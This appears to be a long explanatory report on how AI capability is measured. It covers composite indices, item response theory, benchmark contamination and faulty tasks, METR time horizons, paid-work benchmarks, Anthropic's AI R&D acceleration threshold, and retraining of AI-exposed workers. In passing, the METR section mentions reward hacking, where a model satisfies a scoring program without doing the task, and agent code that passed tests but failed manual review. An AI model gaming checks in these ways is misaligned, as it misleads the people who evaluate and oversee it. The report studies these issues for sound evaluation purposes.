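Artificial Analysis converts each result to a number between 0 and 1, and the index is the weighted sum of these numbers times 100. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, so Artificial Analysis first subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. At AA-Briefcase's 15% weight, a gain of 200 Elo points adds 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points to the index, and it would add 3 points if the divisor were 1,000.

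The equal weights for the four categories are a convention, like the half credit that Eloundou and colleagues gave to tasks that need extra software. In June 2026 the weights were unequal, with 34 percent for the category now called knowledge work and 18 percent for general tests.

The total can also hide large differences between the scores it combines. Raschka's (2026) online gallery of AI model designs lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tests. These average 26.05, close to the official total of 26.0. A laboratory choosing a model would learn more from the science score than from the total.

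Small tests make the total less precise than it looks. CritPt has only 40 problems. If we treat them as a sample of the similar problems its makers could have written, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of √(0.25 ÷ 40), or 7.9 percentage points. CritPt has 10 percent of the weight, so this contributes 0.8 points of uncertainty to the index. The same rough calculation for every test except AA-Briefcase gives a standard error of up to about 1.5 points for the total. When two models are compared, their errors partly cancel because they take the same tasks, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is more capable. Running a model five times on the same 40 problems does not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from which problems were included.

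A model's score also depends on the testing conditions. The Decoder reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ranged from 74 to 80 percent depending on the settings. Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same conditions, which makes its comparisons fairer but does not show what the models would score under other conditions.

### A scale fitted across many tests

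An average is fair only if every model takes every test. Old models have rarely taken new tests, and the best new models get nearly everything right on old ones. The research organization Epoch AI therefore builds its index with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

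expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. A test's slope sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of Epoch's tests, both have a difficulty of 145.4. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

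Suppose three invented models have taken some of three tests, each with a slope of 0.1.

| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | – | 50% |
| Model B | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| Model C | – | 73% | 27% | 50% |

The plain averages are identical, although B beat A on both tests they shared and C beat B on both of theirs. Converting each score p into its log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), makes it possible to find the capabilities, because the formula sets the log odds equal to slope × (capability − difficulty). A score of 73 percent has log odds of 1, so dividing by the slope of 0.1 puts the model 10 points above the test. A score of 27 percent puts it 10 points below. Model A is therefore 10 points above the easy test and 10 below the medium one. B is level with the medium test, 20 points above the easy one and 20 below the hard one. C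 is 10 above the medium test and 10 below the hard one. These distances are all consistent if B is 10 points more capable than A, and C is 10 more capable than B. A has no observed score on the hard test, but it is 30 points below that test, so the formula predicts a score of about 5 percent.

Real scores are noisier, and the slopes are unknown. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and publishes a 90 percent range for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the extremes carry little information.

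The fit also assumes that whether a result is missing is unrelated to how well the model did. If a developer publishes only flattering scores, its model will look more capable than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and reduces it by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are flattering.

### Why capability did not rise by 26 percent

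The three-model example fixes only the distances between models. Scores of 140, 150 and 160 predict the same test results as scores of 40, 50 and 60. Doubling every distance and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the unit, and Epoch does this after the fitting by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The Celsius scale is set the same way, using the freezing and boiling points of water.

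Lund and colleagues report that frontier capability has risen by about 26.0 percent since GPT-4, which scored 126 on Epoch's index. This implies a score of about 159 for the newer model, but the percentage depends on where Epoch set the zero point. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, GPT-4 would have 26 and the newer model 59, and the same progress would be a rise of 127 percent. The index's anchors would then be 30 and 50, which are no less reasonable than 130 and 150. Epoch says that absolute values on the index are "meaningless by themselves." Lund and colleagues don't need the percentage to show that the 2023 exposure scores describe a much weaker model than today's.

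Ratios of differences do not depend on a scale's zero or unit. The 33 points are 1.65 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out less than 14 months apart. Epoch AI calculates that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. The newer rate is 2.3 times the older one on any version of the scale.

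Comparing speeds requires that 10 points represent the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Epoch AI says that in theory they do, but this follows from its choice of a logistic curve. A researcher could stretch the upper part of the scale and adjust the curves to match, which would make the acceleration larger without changing the predicted scores or the order of the models. Checking a different measure can therefore help. Epoch AI found that progress also sped up on METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, but by 40 percent in October 2024 rather than the 90 percent it found on its own index that April.

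The Intelligence Index has a more natural zero, since a model that fails nearly everything scores close to 0. A model that scores 60 has earned twice as many points as one that scores 30, but it isn't necessarily twice as capable, because scores depend on how hard the test makers made the tasks.

### When two capability indices agree

Both indices scored the following seven models, all released between 9 June and 16 July 2026. The first column of figures is from version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, and the second is from Epoch's data of 1 September.

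| Model | Intelligence Index | Epoch index (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | 153.9 (152.4–155.9) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 156.2 (153.8–158.6) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 154.3 (152.1–156.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) |

Newer models have since appeared, and in November OpenAI took second place on the Intelligence Index with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Across the seven older models, the Intelligence Index and Epoch's index correlate at 0.89. Both rank the same three models highest, though the ranges for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap too much for Epoch's data to show which is better. The indices disagree about GPT-5.6 Luna, which is above Grok 4.5 on one and below it on the other.

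Two indices that share tests will agree to some extent for that reason alone. If each averages ten tests and five are common to both, the two averages would correlate at about 0.5 even if results on all fifteen tests were unrelated. An analyst should therefore recalculate one index without the shared tests before counting the agreement as evidence.

Time can also produce a high correlation. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Almost every test score has risen since 2023, so any two indices will correlate strongly across three years of models. The seven models in the table came out within six weeks of each other, so time can't explain the 0.89 correlation.

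If one factor does summarize most benchmark results, it may be general ability, but it could also have other causes. Many tests share a format. For example, a model with a lot of command-line practice will do well on both Terminal-Bench tests in the Intelligence Index. Developers may be training for the same popular benchmarks. Larger training runs may also improve most skills at once, even if those skills don't depend on one another, in which case the index partly measures how much computing a developer could afford.

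New tests can separate some of these explanations. Epoch AI plots models' scores on one benchmark against the scores its index predicts, and also against the amount of computing used to train them. If the index predicts results on an unfamiliar kind of test that was not used to fit it, shared formats and training targets become less likely explanations. If it still predicts well among models trained with similar amounts of computing, the scale of training becomes a less likely explanation. Few developers publish their computing figures, so the second check covers a limited set of models.

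A good general factor can still mislead someone interested in one skill. Epoch notes that a specialized model may be very capable in its field but get a low overall score. Epoch's separate scores for mathematics and software help, but they share some tests with the general index, so they are not an independent check on it.

Capability indices can also share inputs with exposure scores. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for particular professions, such as law and finance, that weight the company's tests by how often each capability appears in that field's work. The weights draw on an O\*NET-style list of work activities. If finance jobs score high on both an exposure index and this kind of capability index, the agreement may come partly from similar descriptions of finance work.

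### Leaked questions and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real bugs in open-source software, was one of the most widely reported coding benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training, known as contamination, makes scores too high, while rejecting correct solutions makes them too low.

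Suppose 100 coding tasks include 10 that reject correct solutions and 20 whose answers were in one model's training data. That model can solve 60 percent of sound tasks it hasn't seen. It gets the 20 leaked tasks right, fails the 10 faulty ones and solves 60 percent of the other 70, so it scores 62. This is close to 60 only because the effects of the two faults nearly cancel. An equally capable model that never saw the answers solves 60 percent of the 90 sound tasks and scores 54.

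Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, looked for faults on a much larger scale. They had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including ones that developers had used in five recent model releases. It found major faults, which make a task unsolvable as written, in 25.7 percent of the tasks and minor faults in another 15.1 percent. In a typical case, the instructions say to sort some records without specifying the order, but the test accepts only one order. Major faults affected about 13 percent of tasks in mathematics and 14 percent in coding, but 42 percent in both medicine and AI safety, where regulators may most want reliable scores.

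The auditor also makes mistakes. An audit by Wang and colleagues caught 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 independently fixed, and 58 percent of its findings closely matched one of those problems. For two scientific benchmarks, 50 and 41 percent of the findings closely matched a known fault. These lists of known faults are incomplete, so an unmatched finding may still be right. Even if only half of the flagged tasks were faulty, about one task in eight would be faulty.

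Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of models. The rise alone is weak evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing hard tasks would also raise scores. Repairing the tasks and testing again is more convincing. Epoch did this with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and corrected errors in 42 percent of them. Scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

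A test with no faulty questions can still measure the wrong thing. Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of language model benchmarks, finds that roughly half aim to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. It also finds that 38 percent reuse existing benchmarks or exams, which makes it more likely that models have seen the questions. According to Briefly's *AI benchmarks hampered by bad science*, the review covered 445 benchmarks, and only 16 percent of them used rigorous methods to compare models. A composite index can average out unrelated errors, but leaked questions raise many of its component scores together.

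Developers can also train a model heavily for a test without seeing its answers. Epoch warns that this inflates some scores and says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do it more, so the gap between those models and proprietary ones could be larger than it looks. Artificial Analysis has responded with private tests, and in September 2026 it announced that private material made up 40 percent of its index, double the earlier share (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Keeping a test private protects it from leaks but also stops outsiders from finding errors like those in FrontierMath. An auditor who agreed to keep the questions confidential could check for such errors.

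### What replacing a test does to a trend

Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. It dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it, and it replaced other tests with harder ones. AA-Omniscience is the only January test that the company had neither dropped nor replaced by November, and it has upgraded that one too. New tests and new editions of existing tests made up 65 percent of the weight in version 5.0. The company says it held back some updates to keep the index stable during major model launches.

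Suppose an old and a new version of an index give these scores:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| L | 30 | not tested |
| M | 70 | 45 |
| N | 80 | 60 |

Model M scores 70 on the old version of an index and 45 on the new one, while model N scores 80 and 60. A newspaper that plots M's old score and then N's new score will show AI getting worse, although N beats M on both versions. The index maker can avoid this by testing the same models on both versions and using the results to convert scores between them, as exam boards do. Here a 10-point gap on the old version becomes a 15-point gap on the new one, which gives new = 1.5 × old − 60. The formula fits M and N, but it gives model L, which scored 30 on the old version, an impossible score of −15. A test hard enough to separate strong models often gives weak ones scores close to zero, so the conversion is reliable only in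 the range of models that took both versions. An index maker should retest models from across the whole range and mark on the chart where the version changes.

Raschka keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 apart for this reason. In early November 2026, 87 models in Raschka's gallery had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a version 5.0 total. Even small updates can change scores. A patch in August changed the models that grade answers and updated one test. It slightly raised scores overall, though the models being graded were the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

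Epoch's method handles the replacement of tests better because old tests stay in the calculation, and models that took both old and new tests connect the two. But every new result can change earlier scores. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in the data behind Epoch's report on the 2024 acceleration and 153.06 in the September 2026 data. That shift is well within the model's range, but anyone who tracks progress should take all the scores from the same release.

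Comparisons between models released several years apart are less reliable. GPT-4 would score near zero on many current tests, and current models score near 100 percent on many of the tests it took, so they have to be compared through a chain of models released in between. GPT-4's 90 percent range is about 9 points wide, compared with about 2 points for GPT-5.1, a close successor to the GPT-5 anchor. If newer models have seen the answers to an old test used as a link, the whole chain will exaggerate progress.

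Scores on two versions of a scale cannot be compared if too few results link the versions. The reference page *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic copied Epoch's method for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. So few results link Anthropic's tests to the public ones that a score of 160 on its internal index may represent a quite different level of capability from a 160 on Epoch's.

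## Checking that capability scores carry over to real work and real risks

A score on any of these scales summarizes test results. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do a job, or whether it has become dangerous, has to extrapolate from those results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None of the six, which included the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. The index may rank those two correctly, but a top rank does not show that a model meets an employer's standard.

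### Difficulty measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses capability in hours of human work to make it easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests models on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as a 4-hour task, because 4 is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's guess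 or the time from a quality check. Each model attempts every task six times. Software scores the attempts, and staff review the ones that look like reward hacking, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success P on a task that takes a person t hours:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

The horizon is h, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half whatever b is. With h = 8 hours and b = 1, the curve gives these chances:

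| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

A model with an "8-hour horizon" reaches 80 percent reliability only on 2-hour tasks if the slope, b, is 1. With the same horizon, the 80 percent point is 4 hours if b is 2 and 30 minutes if b is 0.5. Anyone who plans to let a model work unsupervised needs the 80 percent figure, or a stricter one. METR publishes the 80 percent horizon but not a 99 percent one, which would require many more very short tasks and would change a lot if a few tasks were faulty.

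METR fits the same kind of curve as Epoch AI, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of a task. Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' results, whereas METR measures it by timing people, so METR's unit has a meaning outside the tests. An eight-hour horizon is twice as long as a four-hour one, but a model with the longer horizon is not necessarily twice as useful.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time the model spends working. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Retrying a failed task also won't always work, though the 50 percent chance of success is often taken to mean that it will. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time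 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How far to trust the latest horizons

The latest published time horizons are about one human work week. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of that length, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

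Estimates this high have been uncertain all year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks, that the human times for those tasks were more often guesses, and that the best models could already do nearly all the tasks in the suite. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes much longer tasks, which should help, but timing several people on a week-long task is expensive.

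Capability estimates also depend on the tasks used to measure them. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, though the models were the same. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. In a year, a 5-hour horizon would grow to about 23 hours at the slower rate and 34 at the faster one.

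*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were far less stable, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that half its testers fail. METR notes that its testers lacked the background knowledge of someone who does such work daily, so their times are probably too long, which would make the horizons too long as well.

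These errors mostly cancel out in the trend because they affect every model alike. One error might not cancel out. If stronger testers tended to get harder tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. Until it is checked, the horizons are better evidence that AI is improving quickly than that a given model can do 40 hours of work.

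### Clean tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople repost METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge workforce. METR rejects that inference. Its human testers resemble new hires or freelancers with no prior context, and its tasks come mainly from three technical fields. Software can grade those tasks, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

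METR's own experiments support the critics on the main point. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. The November update tried tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning, which has driven progress in coding and mathematics, is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer.

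Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work by comparing METR-style horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about their models' work inside the companies. For matched models, the 80 percent horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September, Naam gets 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch's index, so the comparison includes the error of that conversion.

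Much of such a gap can come from requests that fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing data or an instruction nobody could follow. Take a model with a 40-hour horizon and b = 1, so that its 80 percent horizon is 10 hours, and suppose that some share of real requests always fails:

| Requests that always fail | 80 percent horizon on all requests |
|---|---|
| None | 10 hours |
| 15% | 2.5 hours |
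| 19% | 30 minutes |
| 20% or more | none, even for the shortest tasks |

In the second row, the model succeeds on 0.85 × P of all requests, so P has to be 0.94 to reach 80 percent, and the curve gives that value at 2.5 hours. The 80 percent horizon on messy work can therefore be twenty times shorter even though the model is equally skilled on sound tasks. Naam's ratios are good evidence against leaving models unsupervised on real research, but poor evidence that the models are 33 times less capable than METR's chart implies.

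### Tests that sample paid work

Other researchers start from work that people already pay for. OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, along with a finished product. Other members of the same profession then compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at publication, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 percent of comparisons.

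The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published that October, consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, many in design, architecture, video and games. Human graders looked at the client's brief and the freelancer's product, then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent.

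The 47.6 and 2.5 percent figures both describe models available in autumn 2025, so progress in AI cannot explain the difference. Task length explains some of it, since GDPval tasks took professionals about 7 hours on average and the freelance projects took about 29. As a rough check, if the horizon is set to 6.4 hours so that METR's curve with b = 1 gives 47.6 percent at 7 hours, the curve gives 18 percent at 29 hours. The rest probably comes from the kind of work and the grading standard. AI models are better at producing documents than 3D models or edited video. GDPval gives credit for each favorable comparison, while a single corrupted file can make a whole freelance project unacceptable.

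FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes to software by whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic reported the next month that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in its comparison. Maintainers may reject working code that is hard to read or changes more than it should, so this grading is closer to the manual review in METR's 2025 experiment than to the test cases. But it covers only one kind of work, and accepting a change does not show that a maintainer would let the model decide what to change next.

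| Measure | What it samples | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Self-contained technical tasks, timed on people | A program accepts the result |
| GDPval | Work products from 44 occupations | Professionals rate it as good as a colleague's or better |
| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept it |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to existing software projects | The maintainer would merge it |

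For officials, GDPval is the better guide to whether AI can produce a competent first draft, and the Remote Labor Index to whether clients can already do without freelancers. Whichever they use, they need a current score, because several stronger generations of models have replaced those tested in 2025. The Remote Labor Index, on which models scored 2.5 percent, leaves more room to show progress than GDPval, on which they scored 48 percent.

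None of these tests includes physical work or work done in conversation with customers. Secretaries spend a great deal of their day talking with customers, so a large share of their job could stay the same even if a model scored perfectly on GDPval.

### Expert ratings in nine domains

The 2025 AI Capability Indicators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cover a wider range of abilities. Experts wrote a five-level scale for each of nine domains: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. The top level represents human-equivalent performance. Experts placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every domain.

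The scales rate each domain separately, so a strong result in language can't offset a weak one in manipulation, as it could in an average. They also cover abilities that have few good benchmarks. But they depend on experts' judgment, just as exposure scores depend on raters, so the same checks apply. For example, two panels could rate the same systems separately, and the OECD could publish how often they chose the same level.

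The levels also only rank performance. Moving from 2 to 3 may take far more progress than moving from 3 to 4, so an analyst should not average the nine ratings or plot them as a growth rate. With only five levels, a system can improve a great deal without changing its rating. The ratings become outdated quickly because expert panels take time to meet and models change every few months. An analyst who used the 2025 ratings to judge current AI would badly underestimate its language and problem-solving abilities.

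To draw conclusions about jobs, a user would still have to decide what level each job requires in each domain. A receptionist may need level 4 in social interaction to handle an angry visitor but only level 2 to confirm an appointment. Exposure scores have the same difficulty, since somebody has to rate the jobs.

### A threshold that triggers action

The extrapolation matters most when a score changes what a developer is allowed or obliged to do. Several AI companies have published safety policies that name dangerous capabilities in advance and commit the company to act when a model reaches them. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, which applies if the company either observes that acceleration or expects it. On November 10, 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold,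 basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion from observation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, conducted about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

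METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been 1.18. AI then multiplied the pace by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. On these figures, AI's contribution is smaller than the near-doubling of overall progress, so a policy has to specify whether it refers to AI's contribution or the total speedup.

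Anyone who relies on the threshold needs an argument with several steps, and outsiders can check some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before | Public models' results on public tests, but not the many private tests in Anthropic's index |
| The result does not depend on the tests, models and dates chosen | METR's published range, which runs from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold |
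| Gains on well-specified tasks mean similar gains in research | METR's tests of judgment, which so far suggest smaller gains |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | Little beyond METR's own estimate |
| The pace will continue or rise | Nothing until later models appear |
| The response is strong enough for the risk | The safeguards that the company describes |

News reports can omit the third claim entirely. METR's finding concerned well-specified tasks, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), carrying an Associated Press story, opened by describing Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) kept the distinction and noted that the findings may not apply to more complex work. The threshold still matters despite this doubt, because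 faster progress on coding and experiments could shorten the time available for safety work even if models remained poor at choosing research directions.

### What the redactions leave

METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern because details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine them. The removed pages therefore might not settle the matter.

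Earlier reviews suggest why a second opinion is useful. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic relied partly on a small, coarse staff survey, and its summary counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so outside readers could not have found all these problems.

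Staff surveys have a further weakness even when the sample is large. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed that AI adds from the value it adds. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in an hour instead of a day. The work went eight times faster, but if only one chart was worth making, the project gained about as much as if the researcher had made that chart by hand. Staff who report the speedup will overstate the progress of the research.

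By August the issue was more directly about the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. After METR's assessment, Cotra went further, writing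 that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked already crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

If a company can declare a threshold met based on what it expects future models to do, it can act before the danger arrives. But its claim is also harder to refute, because weak results from current models do not contradict a forecast about later ones. Anthropic could make its forecast checkable by publishing how much it expects its index to rise by a given date, and what result would lead it to withdraw the claim. A second evaluator, with the same access and a duty of confidentiality, could repeat METR's analysis without first seeing its conclusions. Outsiders would then have two independent analyses, though they would still have to trust someone about the data.

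## From score to decision: cut-offs, targeting and consequences

An agency with an accurate ranking of exposed occupations still has to show that using it does more good than spending the same money without it. If a training course raised every worker's later pay by the same amount, assigning places at random would produce the same total gain as assigning them by a perfect ranking. Targeting by exposure makes sense only if exposed workers gain more from the help, or need it more, than the people who would otherwise have received it.

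### Does training help exposed workers?

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues studied 1.9 million spells of US government-funded job training between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar workers who used the same services but received only job-search help. Training raised the quarterly earnings of people from highly exposed occupations by about $1,000 before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues think this is mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations.

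This is good evidence for training exposed workers, but not for selecting trainees by exposure. Trainees from low-exposure occupations had high returns throughout, so an agency that gave their places to highly exposed workers before 2020 would probably have reduced the total gain.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports less encouraging results, based on more than 23 million records from the same federal program for 2017 to 2023. Participants rarely moved into work that was less exposed to automation, and many went back to their old field. Those who did well mostly did so through higher pay. Some of that increase may have been a return to their usual earnings, since people tend to seek help when their earnings are unusually low.

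The two studies may conflict partly because they measure exposure differently. The Google DeepMind study looks at how routine a job's tasks are, so a data entry clerk who becomes a warehouse packer would have left AI-exposed work but not routine work. Hyman and colleagues also compare people who took a course with other workers seeking help, which accounts for the bad patch but not for motivation. People who sign up for a course may be keener than similar people who don't, and might have earned more without it.

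### Where the line falls

A training program has to accept or reject each applicant, so somebody has to pick a cut-off score. If it is 0.5, workers in an occupation scored 0.49 get nothing and those in one scored 0.51 get a place, though a second rating could easily reverse the order of the two scores. If scores typically vary by 0.05 from one rating to the next, an occupation that would average 0.52 over many ratings will fall below the cut-off about one time in three.

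If a large occupation scores near the cut-off, a small shift in the cut-off can greatly change the number of workers above it. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) lists general office clerks at 50 percent exposure. Raising the cut-off from 49 to 51 percent would exclude all 2.5 million of them.

The method matters even more than the exact cut-off. At a 50 percent cut-off, using the human labels of Eloundou and colleagues, 2.3 percent of occupations are exposed on α, 21.6 percent on β and 47.3 percent on the upper-bound measure (ζ in the 2023 paper). The choice of rating model has a similar effect. Yin told Northwestern University that one model put 3 percent of occupations in the high-risk group and another put 51 percent. When Mouchel and colleagues added context to the version of their index fitted to Claude use, 136 occupations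 with 19.8 million workers dropped below 0.5 and none rose above it.

The method also changes which workers are above the cut-off. Under the 2023 scores, 4.7 percent of the lowest-paid fifth of American workers are in occupations above 0.5, compared with 34.2 percent of the highest-paid fifth. Under Mouchel and colleagues' context-and-fitted version, the figures are 0.5 and 38.4 percent. A program that switched to the newer scores would reach almost no low-paid workers. Mouchel and colleagues warn that a low score for physical or low-wage work reflects a lack of documented AI uses and does not mean the work is safe.

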